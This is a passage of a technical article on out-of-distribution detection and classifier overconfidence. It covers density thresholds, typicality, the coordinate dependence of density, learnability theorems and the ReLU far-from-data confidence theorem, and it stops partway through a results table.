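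This last step also causes problems for detectors that examine the representation instead of the confidence. Li and colleagues trained a network on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Their detector measured how far each image's representation was from those of the training classes. Its AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the representations of dogs overlapped heavily with those of cats. The network only had to tell cats from vehicles, and features that do this need not distinguish cats from dogs.

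A network with only three classes is an easy example for this argument, however. Separating a thousand classes takes many more features, and some of them may also help to identify unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues agree that larger models and more varied training data help, but they found that the problem shrinks slowly. They trained a linear classifier to separate familiar from unfamiliar photographs, using the network's representations of both. A real detector could not be trained on the unfamiliar photographs it would later face. Even with this advantage and the largest network they tested, the classifier's AUROC was more than 5 points short of perfect on photographs of classes outside ImageNet.

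### Why the posterior of a generative classifier has the same problem

A generative classifier that fits both bell curves correctly has exactly the same posterior, 1/(1 + e⁻²ˣ), so it is equally confident about x = 10. Only the density it assigns to that point, 5 × 10⁻¹⁹, shows that the point is unlike the training data.

The posterior of a generative classifier can also confidently favor the class whose mean is farther from the input. If the right-hand class has a standard deviation of 2 and the left-hand class is unchanged, an input of −10 is 9 standard deviations from the left-hand mean but only 5.5 from the right-hand mean. Bayes' rule therefore assigns it to the right-hand class, with only about 2 chances in 100 billion that it belongs to the left. This is correct for these curves because the wider class produces more extreme values in both directions, and the right-hand class is more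 probable for every x below about −3.6. Ordinary logistic regression can place only one boundary on the line, so it would assign −10 to the left-hand class, also with near certainty. The generative model's density at −10 is about 3 × 10⁻⁸, low enough for a check on p(x) to flag the input.

The posterior far from the data depends on the shape the designer assumes for each class's tails. A Cauchy distribution has a peak like a bell curve but falls off much more slowly. If both classes follow Cauchy distributions with peaks at −1 and +1 and a scale of 1, the posterior for the right-hand class is 0.83 at x = 1 but only 0.60 at x = 10, and it approaches 0.5 further out. A discriminative classifier could use the same formula for its score, and its confidence would then fall in the same way.

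The argument is therefore correct about posteriors, but it does not show that discriminative training makes them more confident than generative training does.

### Early demonstrations on images

Nguyen and colleagues showed how extreme real networks' errors could be. They tested LeNet, a small network trained on handwritten digits from MNIST, and AlexNet, trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs. An evolutionary algorithm made random changes to a population of images and kept each change that raised the network's confidence in any class. One version changed pixels directly, starting from random noise, while another changed small programs that draw regular patterns.

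For every digit, fewer than 50 generations were enough to evolve images that looked nothing like digits but that LeNet labelled as that digit with at least 99.99% confidence. AlexNet was harder to fool. After 20,000 generations of changing pixels, the median confidence over the thousand classes was 21.59%, although images for 45 classes reached at least 99%. When the images were made of regular patterns instead, the median was 88.11% after 5,000 generations.

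Many of these patterns contained features distinctive of the class. The "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" had red stitching on a white background. Repeating such a feature often raised the confidence a little, even when real objects never have that many copies. This fits the argument that a classifier needs only the features that separate its classes.

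Nguyen and colleagues proposed the difference between p(y|x) and p(x,y) as their leading explanation. They suggested that a model of the joint distribution might assign such images a low p(x), which a system could use to discount its confidence in the label. They couldn't test this because the generative models of the time did not scale to ImageNet. Searching for high-confidence images also shows only that they exist, not how often a classifier would be given one by chance.

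Wang and colleagues trained a network on MNIST digits, then tested it on images that nobody had designed to fool it. The test set mixed about 10,000 digits with 31,460 characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwriting in 50 alphabets, after some of the characters that looked like digits had been removed. The network gave 5,644 images a confidence of 1, the highest value its arithmetic could represent, and 343 of these (about 6%) were Omniglot characters. Even the strictest confidence threshold would therefore have accepted some unfamiliar images.

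The same figures show that confidence still helped distinguish familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. About 53% of the digits received the maximum confidence, compared with 1.1% of the Omniglot characters. The experiment shows that high confidence does not guarantee a familiar input, but it does not support the stronger claim that a discriminative classifier has no sense of unfamiliarity.

Li and Hoiem studied covariate shift, where one of the known labels is still correct. For example, they trained a network to classify faces as male or female using people aged 18 to 59, then tested it on younger and older people. They also tested a cat-and-dog classifier on new breeds, and a classifier that sorts animals into four broad groups on new species within those groups.

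| Task | Errors, familiar inputs | Errors, unfamiliar inputs | ECE, familiar inputs | ECE, unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male or female, new ages | 2.8% | 14.7% | 0.013 | 0.109 |
| Cat or dog, new breeds | 1.6% | 9.5% | 0.010 | 0.078 |
| Animal group, new species | 10.4% | 29.1% | 0.048 | 0.187 |

When the face classifier was at least 99% confident, it was 12 times more likely to be wrong about people from the new age groups than about people from the familiar one. This experiment shows that such errors occur in realistic conditions. It does not establish their cause, because Li and Hoiem did not measure p(x) or test a generative classifier.

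The best remedy they tried still used discriminative classifiers. They trained ten networks from different random starting points, applied temperature scaling and averaged the outputs, so that disagreement between the networks lowered the confidence. On the unfamiliar faces, this cut the cross-entropy from 0.542 to 0.363. The share of wrong labels did not change, so the improvement came from less extreme probabilities.

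Li and colleagues object that this sort of uncertainty disappears as the training set grows. With unlimited data, the model's parameters would be known exactly, so no disagreement would remain, but unfamiliar inputs would still exist. To demonstrate this, they trained a linear layer on fixed representations of airplanes, dogs and trucks, with a range of possible weights instead of a single estimate. Detection of unfamiliar inputs got worse as they added data. The objection is strong for a linear layer, which applies the same weights to every input. It is less clear for a whole network, because training data do not constrain p(y|x) far from the training examples, and networks that agree on all familiar inputs could still disagree there.

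### Refusing inputs with low density

Bishop's 1994 paper *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* treated novel inputs as an important source of errors in industrial neural networks. It described a measure of an input's novelty and tested it on monitoring oil flow in pipelines. Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020), in *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe the resulting rule as a threshold on the logarithm of the input's density, p(x). The system accepts inputs above the threshold and rejects the rest. Smyth cites earlier uses of density thresholds from 1977 and 1993.

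In the example with two equal bell curves, a density threshold of about 0.051 accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs, those between −2.65 and 2.65. It accepts x = 1, where the density is 0.23, and rejects x = 10, where the density is below the threshold by a factor of about 10¹⁷. It also rejects x = 3, although the posterior there is 0.998 and the label would nearly always be right. A lower threshold would accept more inputs like x = 3, but also more strange ones.

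The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) calls this novelty rejection and contrasts it with ambiguity rejection, the refusal of inputs that could plausibly belong to more than one class. A generative classifier can do both, refusing x = 10 because p(x) is low and x = 0 because the posterior is 0.5. A discriminative classifier on its own can refuse only x = 0.

Turner proposed building the refusal into training instead. To the usual penalties for errors and complexity, the loss would add one that grows with the share of the input space assigned to known classes. The classifier would then label most of the space "unknown" by default. This leads to much the same region as a density threshold. The smallest region that contains 95% of the probability is the one where the density is above some threshold, because swapping any part of it for a less dense part would take more space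 to hold the same probability. In the example, that region is again the interval from −2.65 to 2.65.

The main difficulty is measuring the volume, since nobody can run a classifier on every possible image. Turner suggested estimating the volume within the short codes of a variational autoencoder, but the post reports no experiments. The form of the loss matters too, because, as a reader commented, a classifier could reach zero loss by calling everything unknown if the loss multiplied the volume by the error instead of adding the two.

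The early evidence for density thresholds came from small problems. According to Morningstar and colleagues, Bishop fitted a density to four classes described by 16 features, and a threshold on that density detected inputs from a fifth class. They suggest that this result may have been a coincidence or depended on the small number of features, because later researchers found that deep generative models often give out-of-distribution images a higher density than in-distribution ones.

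### Classification by synthesis

Wang and colleagues proposed a generative method that does not require a value for p(x). They trained a separate image generator for each digit, using either variational autoencoders or generative adversarial networks. To classify an image, the method works as follows:

1. For each digit, it searches for the generator's closest match to the image, measured by the distance between their pixel values.
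2. It compares the best matches from all ten generators and chooses the digit whose match is closest.
3. It uses the closeness of that match as its confidence, and refuses the image if even the best match is too far away.

The variational autoencoders classified 98.35% of MNIST test digits correctly and the generative adversarial networks 97.81%. Matching each digit to the most similar training image gave 96.91%. The discriminative network was more accurate than either generative version on ordinary digits, but the generative versions did better on the mixture of digits and Omniglot characters when the threshold was strict. Raising the threshold far enough reduced their error rate to zero, which was impossible with the discriminative network. The discriminative network had given one Omniglot character its highest possible confidence, but the closest generated digit to that character was about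 ten times further away than is typical for a real digit.

A combination of the two worked best. The generators accepted or rejected each image, and the discriminative network labeled the accepted ones. Whatever share of images was accepted, the combination made no more errors than the discriminative network alone, and often made fewer. The result supports pairing a classifier with a separate detector, as defenders of discriminative learning recommend.

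A generator can produce images outside its class, so an unfamiliar image might happen to match one of them. In one of Wang and colleagues' own errors, the generator for the digit 8 could produce something close to a particular 5, even though its training data contained only 8s. They are therefore too optimistic when they argue that a generator trained without elephants could never produce one, and that an elephant would always be a poor match. Pixel distance is also a crude measure of similarity, and they knew of no generative models at the time that could reliably capture images as complex as those in ImageNet.

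### Adding a class for everything else

Another option is to give the classifier an extra class for strange inputs, which Nguyen and colleagues tried by retraining their networks with the evolved images labelled as that class. This helped AlexNet considerably, lowering its median confidence in newly evolved images from 88.1% to 11.7%. It did not help LeNet, because even after they had repeated the process 15 times and the extra class made up a quarter of the training set, evolution still produced unrecognisable images that the network labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence.

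Smyth added an "unknown" class without collecting any examples of it. A discriminative network gives the probability of each known class, on the assumption that one of them is correct. A separate density, fitted to all the training inputs together, then helps to calculate the probability that this assumption is false. By Bayes' rule,

p(unknown|x) = p(x|unknown) p(unknown) / [p(x|unknown) p(unknown) + p(x|known) p(known)]

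and the system multiplies the network's probability for each known class by 1 − p(unknown|x). Unlike a density that merely accompanies the posterior, this lowers the confidence in every known label when an input is strange.

To apply this to the two equal bell curves, suppose that 1% of inputs are unknown and that they are spread evenly between −20 and 20, so that p(x|unknown) is 0.025. At x = 1 the probability of "unknown" is about 0.1%, and the probability of the right-hand class stays close to 0.88. At x = 10 the probability of the right-hand class falls from near certainty to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵. "Unknown" becomes more likely than not beyond a distance of about 4.65 from zero, where p(x) is about 0.00025. The formula therefore acts as a density threshold whose level is set by the assumptions about unknown inputs.

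Smyth tested this on an antenna at Goldstone, California, with a network trained to recognise normal operation and three common faults. Between the eighth and tenth minutes of one test, the combined system reported an unknown condition. This looked like a false alarm at first, but the sensor records later showed large disturbances of unknown origin. Versions without the density also detected a problem, but labelled it as one of the known faults. A purely generative classifier was about as good as the combined system at detecting unknown conditions, but significantly worse at telling the known ones apart. When Smyth left known faults out of the network's training and presented them later, the combined system identified them as unknown every time.

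The weak point is the choice of p(x|unknown). If we assumed that the unknown inputs in the example were spread between −200 and 200 instead, "unknown" would become the more likely explanation only beyond a distance of about 5.24, so the system would accept some inputs that it previously refused. We can't determine the right range from the training data, because they contain no unknown inputs. Smyth used an even spread over a limited range of feature values, but called the choice of a density for data of unknown origin "basically ill-posed".

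## The view that training data alone cannot define the unfamiliar

Better models or more data do not remove Smyth's difficulty in choosing a density for unknown inputs. On a third view, even someone who knew the exact density of familiar inputs, p(x), could not tell from it which inputs are unfamiliar. If so, modelling the inputs cannot fully prevent confident errors, because what makes an input unfamiliar depends partly on facts that the training data do not contain. Supporters of this view point out that density depends on how the input is described, that a high-density region can contain almost no probability, and that p(x) means little without another density to compare it with.

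### Density depends on the coordinates

Suppose a factory cuts square tiles, with every side length between 0 and 1 metre equally likely. The density of the side length is 1 throughout that range, so no density threshold can separate a tile with a side of 0.1 m from one with a side of 0.9 m. If we describe the same tiles by their area instead, the density is 5 for the small tile and 0.56 for the large one, and a threshold of 1 would reject every tile with a side longer than half a metre.

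The general rule follows from the fact that relabelling inputs does not change their probability. Let z = f(x) be the new coordinate, where f is smooth and increasing. A short interval of width dx around x becomes an interval of width f′(x)dx around z. Both contain the same inputs, so

p_Z(z) f′(x) dx = p_X(x) dx, and therefore p_Z(f(x)) = p_X(x) / f′(x).

Stretching the scale lowers the density, and squeezing it raises the density. For the tiles, f(x) = x² and f′(x) = 2x, so the density of the area is 1/(2x). With many features, the local change in volume replaces f′(x).

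Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, apply this rule to the cumulative probability F(x), the probability of drawing an input no larger than x. The slope of F at x is p(x), so the new density is p(x)/p(x), or 1, everywhere. In the earlier example of two equal bell curves, x = 1 moves to 0.74 and x = 10 moves to about 1 − 6 × 10⁻²⁰. Their original densities differed by a factor of more than 10¹⁷, but now both are 1. The map is invertible, so it loses no information, but a density threshold can no longer separate the two points. For inputs with several features, transforming each feature in turn, given the features before it, spreads the distribution evenly over a cube.

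A similar construction can produce almost any ranking. For a continuous score s(x) that stays above some positive number, we can use a coordinate whose slope is p(x)/s(x). The new density is p(x) divided by this slope, which equals s(x). For example, s(x) can reverse the original order, so that the rarest inputs get the highest density.

Fixing the shape of the distribution in advance does not help either. Some methods do this by learning a representation in which the data follow a standard bell curve. Le Lan and Dinh prove that, with two or more features, one can swap any two points without changing the overall distribution. They spread the data evenly, rotate a small region so that the two points trade places, and then undo the spreading.

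### Whether a detector should ignore the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh propose the principle that, with unlimited data and model capacity, an anomaly detector's results should not change under any continuous, invertible change of coordinates. They draw an analogy with classification. A photograph of a cat shows a cat whether the file stores it as pixel values or in some other lossless form, and a perfect classifier for one form can be converted into a perfect classifier for the other. They argue that whether an object is anomalous should likewise not depend on the format used to represent it.

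Under this principle, a detector that uses only the distribution of familiar inputs must accept everything or reject everything. A map that swaps two points leaves the distribution unchanged, so the detector must accept the same inputs as before. But the principle also requires it to treat each point as it previously treated the other. It must therefore accept both or reject both, and this holds for any two points. Classification avoids this problem because the labels move with the inputs.

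One can take this as proof that detection needs more information than p(x), or as a reason to reject the principle. Rejecting it is reasonable, since the maps that cause the problem are contrived, and Le Lan and Dinh know of almost no one who scrambles inputs to defeat a detector. But they reply that ordinary coordinates are partly arbitrary too, because manufacturers tune camera sensors for particular subjects and dataset creators shrink their images.

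They also construct an image in which density in ordinary color values conflicts with what people see. Nearly all its pixels are shades of black, about one in a thousand is white, and one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. The black shades cover a thousand times as much of the color space as the white ones, so black and white have the same density, about 0.001. (The article gives a much smaller share for white, but its densities require one in 1,001.) A density threshold can single out only the grey pixels, although a viewer would probably pick the white ones. The threshold is not simply wrong, since the grey pixels are rarer, but the viewer is judging how far a color is from the others. Someone who rejects the principle therefore still has to explain why density in the chosen coordinates is the right standard.

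The exception is an input with zero density, which has zero density in any set of coordinates because zero divided by f′(x) is still zero. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, use this to defend density. They would not expect the distribution behind CIFAR-10, whose images show animals and vehicles, to produce a photograph of a house number. If OOD inputs always have a true density of zero, a perfect model would detect every one, and the failures of real models are estimation errors.

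Zhang and colleagues concede that nobody can test this assumption. Le Lan and Dinh object that adding even a tiny amount of Gaussian noise to the images would make the density positive everywhere. In practice, a finite sample isn't enough to tell a density of zero from a very small one, and a change of coordinates can make a very small density large.

### High density and typical sets

Density is probability per unit of volume, so a small region can have a high density and still contain almost no probability. This matters most when inputs have many features. Take a standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions, where each feature independently follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its density depends only on the distance r from the origin. It is proportional to e^(−r²/2), so it peaks at the origin. But the volume of a thin shell at distance r grows as r⁹⁹⁹, so the probability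 of finding a sample at that distance is proportional to

r⁹⁹⁹ e^(−r²/2)

which peaks at √999, or about 31.6. About 95% of samples lie between 30.2 and 33.0, and the chance of one within 25 of the origin is less than 1 in 10²⁰. The density at 31.6 is lower than at the origin by a factor of about 10²¹⁷. A density threshold would therefore accept the origin as the most familiar input of all, although the distribution practically never produces anything near it.

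Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, illustrate this with a Gaussian over images, centred on a plain grey one. The grey image has the highest density, but samples from the distribution never resemble it. They propose testing whether an input belongs to the typical set, a concept from information theory. Let H be the entropy, the average of −log p(x) over inputs drawn from the distribution. The typical set contains the inputs for which

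|−log p(x) − H| ≤ ε

where ε is a chosen tolerance. (For a batch of inputs, the average of −log p(x) over the batch replaces the single value.) In the Gaussian example the condition simplifies to |r² − 1,000|/2 ≤ ε. A tolerance of 45 gives the shell between 30.2 and 33.0. The origin misses H by 500, so the test rejects it for having too high a density.

Nalisnick and colleagues estimate H from the training data and set the test's tolerance using held-out data. They acknowledge that the test can miss OOD inputs from a distribution whose typical set lies inside the model's.

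In the Gaussian example, an input with all 1,000 features equal to 1 has r² = 1,000, so it passes the typicality test perfectly. But its features average 1, while the averages of genuine samples vary around 0 with a standard deviation of only 0.032. A test based on the average would reject this input and accept the origin, the opposite of what the typicality test does. Li and colleagues use the same contrast between length and average to argue that any notion of typicality involves a subjective choice of what to measure.

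Zhang and colleagues make a related objection with a biased coin that lands heads 75% of the time. In 100 tosses, the most probable single sequence is all heads, but the typical set consists of sequences with about 75 heads. Suppose we remove one sequence with exactly 75 heads from the set and add the all-heads sequence. The new set is the same size and contains slightly more probability, because all heads is about 850 billion times more likely than the sequence it replaced. If we use the typical set because it is small and contains nearly all the probability, the new set is at least as good. The typical set is distinctive because its members are nearly equally probable, but it isn't clear why that should matter for a detector.

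Typicality also depends on the choice of coordinates, because it is defined using p(x). After the map to cumulative probability, the density is 1 everywhere, so −log p(x) and H are both 0 and every input is perfectly typical.

The plain grey image still seems suspicious, with good reason, because a broken camera would produce such an image far more often than the familiar distribution would. But this depends on what broken cameras do, which p(x) does not describe.

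### The missing ratio

Li and colleagues argue that a detector should estimate how likely it is that an input came from a different distribution. With p(x) as the density of in-distribution inputs, we can rewrite Smyth's formula for unknown inputs as odds:

p(OOD|x) / p(in-distribution|x) = [p(x|OOD) / p(x)] × [p(OOD) / p(in-distribution)]

The right-hand bracket is the same for every x, so the ranking of inputs depends only on the ratio p(x|OOD)/p(x). A change of coordinates leaves this ratio unchanged because it divides both densities by the same f′(x). Knowing p(x) gives only the denominator of the ratio.

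In their one-dimensional example, training data follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD data follow the same curve shifted to mean 2. The ratio of the OOD density to the training density is e^(2x − 2).

| x | In-distribution density | OOD density | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.0044 | 0.0000015 | 0.0003 |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.054 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.054 | 0.40 | 7.4 |
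| 3 | 0.0044 | 0.24 | 55 |

A density threshold treats −3 and 3 alike because they are equally rare in the training data. But −3 is almost certainly an ordinary input from the left tail of the training distribution, unless OOD inputs vastly outnumber familiar ones. The OOD distribution explains 3 much better than the training distribution does.

We can measure this loss with the AUROC. Let X be a random in-distribution input and Y a random OOD input. The true density ranks inputs by their distance from 0, so its AUROC is the probability that |Y| > |X|. This happens when Y − X and Y + X have the same sign. They are independent, and each is positive with probability 0.921, so the AUROC is 0.921² + 0.079², or about 0.86.

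If we replace the true density with a bell curve centred far to the left, say at −1,000, we get a terrible model of the training data, but it ranks inputs from left to right, as the ratio does. Its AUROC is the probability that Y > X, which is about 0.92. This is the best any detector can achieve here, so modelling the inputs more accurately can make detection worse.

The example does not show that wrong models are generally better. If the OOD data had a mean of −2 instead, the far-left model's AUROC would fall to 0.08, while the true density's would still be 0.86. The true density is a reasonable choice when OOD inputs could come from either side. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that, when the distributions overlap, some wrong model of the training data beats the right one for almost any particular OOD distribution, but which wrong model does so depends on the OOD distribution.

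If OOD inputs are evenly spread, as Smyth assumed, ranking inputs by the ratio is the same as ranking them by low p(x), which is what a density threshold does. Scott and Blanchard (2009) point out in *Novelty detection* that most work on the subject implicitly assumes this even spread, and that a density threshold can perform arbitrarily badly when the assumption is false. Whether inputs are evenly spread also depends on the coordinates. For example, if the side lengths of square tiles are evenly spread, their areas are not. Choosing coordinates and then applying a density threshold therefore amounts to guessing where OOD inputs will fall.

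### What the impossibility theorems prove

Zhang and colleagues prove that no test of a single input can do better than chance against every possible OOD distribution, even if it uses the exact p(x). Suppose the familiar source is a fair die and the strange one always lands on 4. All six results have the same probability under the fair die, so a test based on p(x) can't distinguish a strange 4 from a familiar one. A test that flags every 4 would detect this strange die but miss one that always lands on 3. The theorem applies only to tests of a single input, and a long run of 4s would soon show that the die isn't fair.

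Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, ask when an algorithm can learn to detect OOD inputs from labelled in-distribution examples alone. They start with a set of possible pairs of distributions, one in-distribution and one OOD, and a set of detectors the algorithm can choose from. Detection is learnable if, as the training set grows, some algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest error possible with those detectors, at a rate that holds for every pair.

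If every pair is allowed, detection is not learnable for any non-trivial set of detectors. The two bell curves show why. With equal numbers of familiar and OOD inputs, the best detector rejects everything above 1 if the OOD mean is 2, and everything below −1 if the OOD mean is −2. Either way, it misclassifies 15.9% of inputs. The training data are the same whichever mean is true, so they cannot determine which detector is best. Rejecting both tails misclassifies 23.7% of inputs in both cases, and more training data would not reduce this error.

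Ordinary classification is learnable for any data distribution if the family of classifiers has a finite VC dimension. Fang and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions on the detectors, a finite VC dimension is not enough to make out-of-distribution (OOD) detection learnable, even when familiar and OOD inputs never overlap.

They also prove a necessary and sufficient condition for detection to be learnable when the number of possible familiar distributions is finite and the input space is bounded. For each familiar distribution, a single detector must be able to come arbitrarily close to the lowest error both on familiar inputs and on every OOD distribution that might accompany them. The two tails fail this condition because no single detector is best for both.

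In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) look for assumptions that would make detection possible. They distinguish between an algorithm that succeeds with some finite amount of data and one for which we can also bound that amount in advance.

| Assumption | Learnable with enough data? | Amount of data bounded in advance? |
|---|---|---|
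| Familiar and OOD inputs do not overlap | No | No |
| A gap of known size separates them | Yes | If the familiar region has a known maximum width |
| No overlap, and one of the two densities is smooth to a known degree | Yes | If the familiar region has a known maximum width |
| No overlap, and the familiar region is convex (has no holes or dents) | Not with two or more features | No |
| As in the row above, and familiar inputs have a continuous distribution | Yes | Not with two or more features |

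The result in the top row is stronger than Fang and colleagues' result because it holds for any set of detectors. It also disproves their conjecture that a finite VC dimension would be enough whenever a perfect detector exists. Each detector in the counterexample accepts every number from 0 to 1 except for a single number. The set of these detectors has a VC dimension of only 1, but a finite sample is not enough to identify which number to leave out.

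The problem is easy to solve if every OOD input is known to lie more than a distance τ from every familiar one. The detector can then accept everything within τ of a training example and never accept an OOD input. For example, suppose familiar inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 10 and τ is 1. One training example in each unit interval is enough for the detector to accept every familiar input, and 100 random examples will include at least one in each interval with a probability above 99.9%.

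These results make the third view more precise and limit it. Training data alone are not enough, but the extra assumption can be much weaker than a full description of the OOD inputs, because knowing how far away they are is enough. This still depends on the coordinates, since stretching or squeezing the input space changes distances and can change how smooth a density is. The theorems also do not imply that detectors must fail on ordinary photographs, because they require a detector to succeed on every pair in a very large set, including pairs that may never occur.

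### Supplying the missing assumption

Defenders of density-based detection can reply that users usually know something about what they want to detect, and can choose a representation to match. Li and colleagues give the example of a training set with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If the two species are equally common, and the breeds within each species are too, an accurate model of the breeds assigns every dog a probability 100 times lower than every cat. This difference is useless for detecting other species. A coarser representation that records only "dog" or "cat" removes the problem, but would not suit someone looking for new breeds. The right representation therefore depends on the purpose, and Li and colleagues warn that it may be hard to specify even when the purpose is clear.

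Le Lan and Dinh add that keeping only relevant features is not enough, because stretching or squeezing those features can still change their densities. Labels shape a trained classifier's representation, but only experiments can show whether distances or densities in that representation reveal new classes.

Another option is to compare p(x) with a chosen reference distribution. Researchers have used a blurred version of the training distribution, the distribution implied by a general-purpose image compressor, and a model of a much broader collection of images. The ratio of the two densities does not depend on the coordinates, so it satisfies Le Lan and Dinh's principle. They consider this ratio more promising than density alone because it makes the assumption explicit, but the reference is still a guess about what OOD inputs will look like.

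Scott and Blanchard show how to replace the guess with data. Suppose that, besides the training examples, we have a batch of unlabelled inputs from the place where the system will be used, and an unknown share π of them are OOD. If p_mix(x) is the density of this batch, then

p_mix(x) / p(x) = (1 − π) + π × p(x|OOD) / p(x)

The left-hand side increases with the missing ratio, so both rank inputs in the same order. In the example with means of 0 and 2, if 10% of the batch is OOD, the left-hand side is 0.90 at x = −3 and 6.4 at x = 3. Ranking by it gives the best possible AUROC, 0.92, and requires neither knowledge of π nor labeled OOD inputs.

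One can estimate the left-hand side by training an ordinary discriminative classifier to tell the training examples from the unlabelled batch. A classifier that learns only p(y|x) can therefore detect unfamiliar inputs if y records which of the two samples an input came from. The method can even detect OOD inputs in regions where p(x) is high, because they make the batch denser there than expected from the training data.

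The method works less well when OOD inputs are rare, because Scott and Blanchard's bound on the excess error grows in proportion to 1/π. If the batch contains none, the classifier is trained to separate two identical distributions, and its output could be arbitrary. They suggest adding a few evenly spread artificial points to the batch, so that the method falls back on a density threshold in that case. The guarantee also covers only OOD inputs from the same distribution as those in the batch, so it does not extend to a kind of fault that first appears later.

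## Does the overconfidence come from the objective or from the network?

Cross-entropy training permits low confidence far from the data as easily as high confidence, so something else must explain why real classifiers are often confident about strange inputs. In the simple example of two equal bell curves, the score 2x grows without limit. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that almost every ReLU network behaves the same way, however many layers it has.

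### The theorem for ReLU networks

Take any input x and multiply it by a factor s. The theorem states that, for almost every x, the network's confidence at sx tends to 1 as s grows. The proof has five steps:

1. Each ReLU unit either outputs zero or passes its input through unchanged. For any fixed pattern of active units, every layer just multiplies by a matrix and adds a constant, so the whole network does too. The inputs that produce one such pattern form a region with flat sides. A network with n units has at most 2ⁿ patterns, so the number of regions is finite.
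2. Each region is convex, which means that a straight line between two of its points stays inside it. A ray from the origin therefore cannot leave a region and come back. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves.
3. In that last region, the logit of class k is vₖ·x + aₖ, where vₖ is a fixed vector and aₖ a fixed number. Along the ray it equals s(vₖ·x) + aₖ, a straight line in s with slope vₖ·x.
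4. The class with the steepest slope eventually overtakes all the others, and its lead over each of them grows in proportion to s.
5. The confidence is 1/(1 + Σ e^(−lead)), summed over the other classes. As the leads grow, the sum shrinks to zero and the confidence tends to 1.

For example, suppose the logits of three classes in the last region are 2s + 1, s + 5 and −s. At s = 10 the first class leads the second by 6, and the confidence is 0.998. At s = 20 the lead is 16 and the confidence is 0.9999999.

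Temperature scaling does not prevent this, because dividing the logits by a constant only slows the growth of the leads. With a temperature of 10, the confidence in the example is 0.83 at s = 20 but 0.9999 at s = 100. Refusing low-confidence inputs does not help either, because these distant inputs have high confidence.

The theorem's one condition is that no two classes share the same vector v in any region. (Hein and colleagues call this having no identical rows, because the vectors are the rows of a matrix.) If the two leading classes in the example both had a slope of 2, the gap between them would stay constant and the confidence would level off below 1. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network violating this condition unless its output were constant, and they know of no way to make training produce identical vectors.

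Ties are possible, however. Consider a two-class network with a single input and the score

max(0, x + 1) − 2 max(0, x) + max(0, x − 1)

This score rises from 0 at x = −1 to 1 at x = 0 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. Beyond x = 1, the slopes 1, −2 and 1 cancel, so the network gives each class a probability of 0.5 at any distance. But if the last term has a weight of 1.001 instead of 1, the score at x = 10,000 is about 10 and the confidence is 0.99995. ReLU networks can therefore represent low confidence far from the data, but only when their weights balance exactly. Minimizing cross-entropy on the training examples does not enforce this balance, because a slope of 0.001 makes almost no difference near the data.

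The proof uses only the linear pieces, regions that extend to infinity, and softmax. It doesn't refer to the loss, the labels or the training data.

The proof also covers networks with convolutions, residual connections, pooling and "leaky" ReLU units, which let a small part of a negative input through. But *Exactness at Inference* (2026) warns that people often overstate its scope, since the theorem is about ReLU. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) points out that layer normalization is an exception, because it rescales each vector of features to a standard size, which keeps the logits bounded however far away the input is. Transformers normally contain such layers, so the theorem does not apply directly to most current language models. A bounded lead can still be large, though,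 and a lead of 10 is enough for a confidence of 0.99995.

### A discriminative network that becomes uncertain

If cross-entropy training caused the overconfidence by itself, every network trained that way would have it. Hein and colleagues proved that radial basis function (RBF) networks do not. An RBF network places a bump at each training example xₗ and computes the logit of class k as

fₖ(x) = Σₗ αₖₗ exp(−γ‖x − xₗ‖²)

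Here ‖x − xₗ‖ is the distance from the input x to the training example xₗ, and γ sets how narrow the bumps are. Training chooses the weights αₖₗ by minimising cross-entropy. The network is discriminative and contains no model of p(x). Far from all the training examples, every bump is close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal and softmax gives each of K classes a probability of about 1/K.

The theorem also gives a distance at which this happens. Let r be the distance from x to the nearest training example. For any two classes, add up the absolute differences between their weights over all the bumps, and let α be the largest such total. One logit can then exceed another by at most α e^(−γr²). It follows that every class probability is within ε of 1/K if

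r² ≥ (1/γ) log(α / log(1 + Kε))

With 10 classes, ε = 0.01, γ = 1 and α = 10, the inner logarithm is log 1.1, or 0.0953. Dividing α by this gives about 105, whose logarithm is 4.65, so r must be at least 2.16. Each class therefore has a probability between 0.09 and 0.11 at any input more than about 2.2 from every training example. Making the weights a hundred times larger only increases this distance to about 3.0.

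RBF networks have not replaced ReLU networks because they rely on a fixed measure of distance. Two photographs of the same object can differ in almost every pixel, and a network that treats them as far apart has trouble generalising from one to the other. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) makes this criticism of Gaussian processes, a family of Bayesian models that often use the same bumps. The guarantee also depends on the coordinates, as any measure of distance does. Hein and colleagues considered it an important open problem to prove a similar guarantee for a class of neural networks.

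### Training for low confidence on noise

Hein and colleagues also kept the ReLU networks and changed the objective. Half of each training batch was noise images, and the loss penalised the network's highest class probability on each of them. They made the noise by shuffling the pixels of training images or drawing pixels at random, then blurring the result and restoring its contrast. In a stronger version, adversarial noise training, they changed each noise image to raise the network's confidence, by up to 0.3 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, and penalised the confidence on the changed image.

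The table shows the average confidence of three networks trained on CIFAR-10. The lowest possible confidence is 0.1. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

| | Ordinary training | Noise training | Adversarial noise training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
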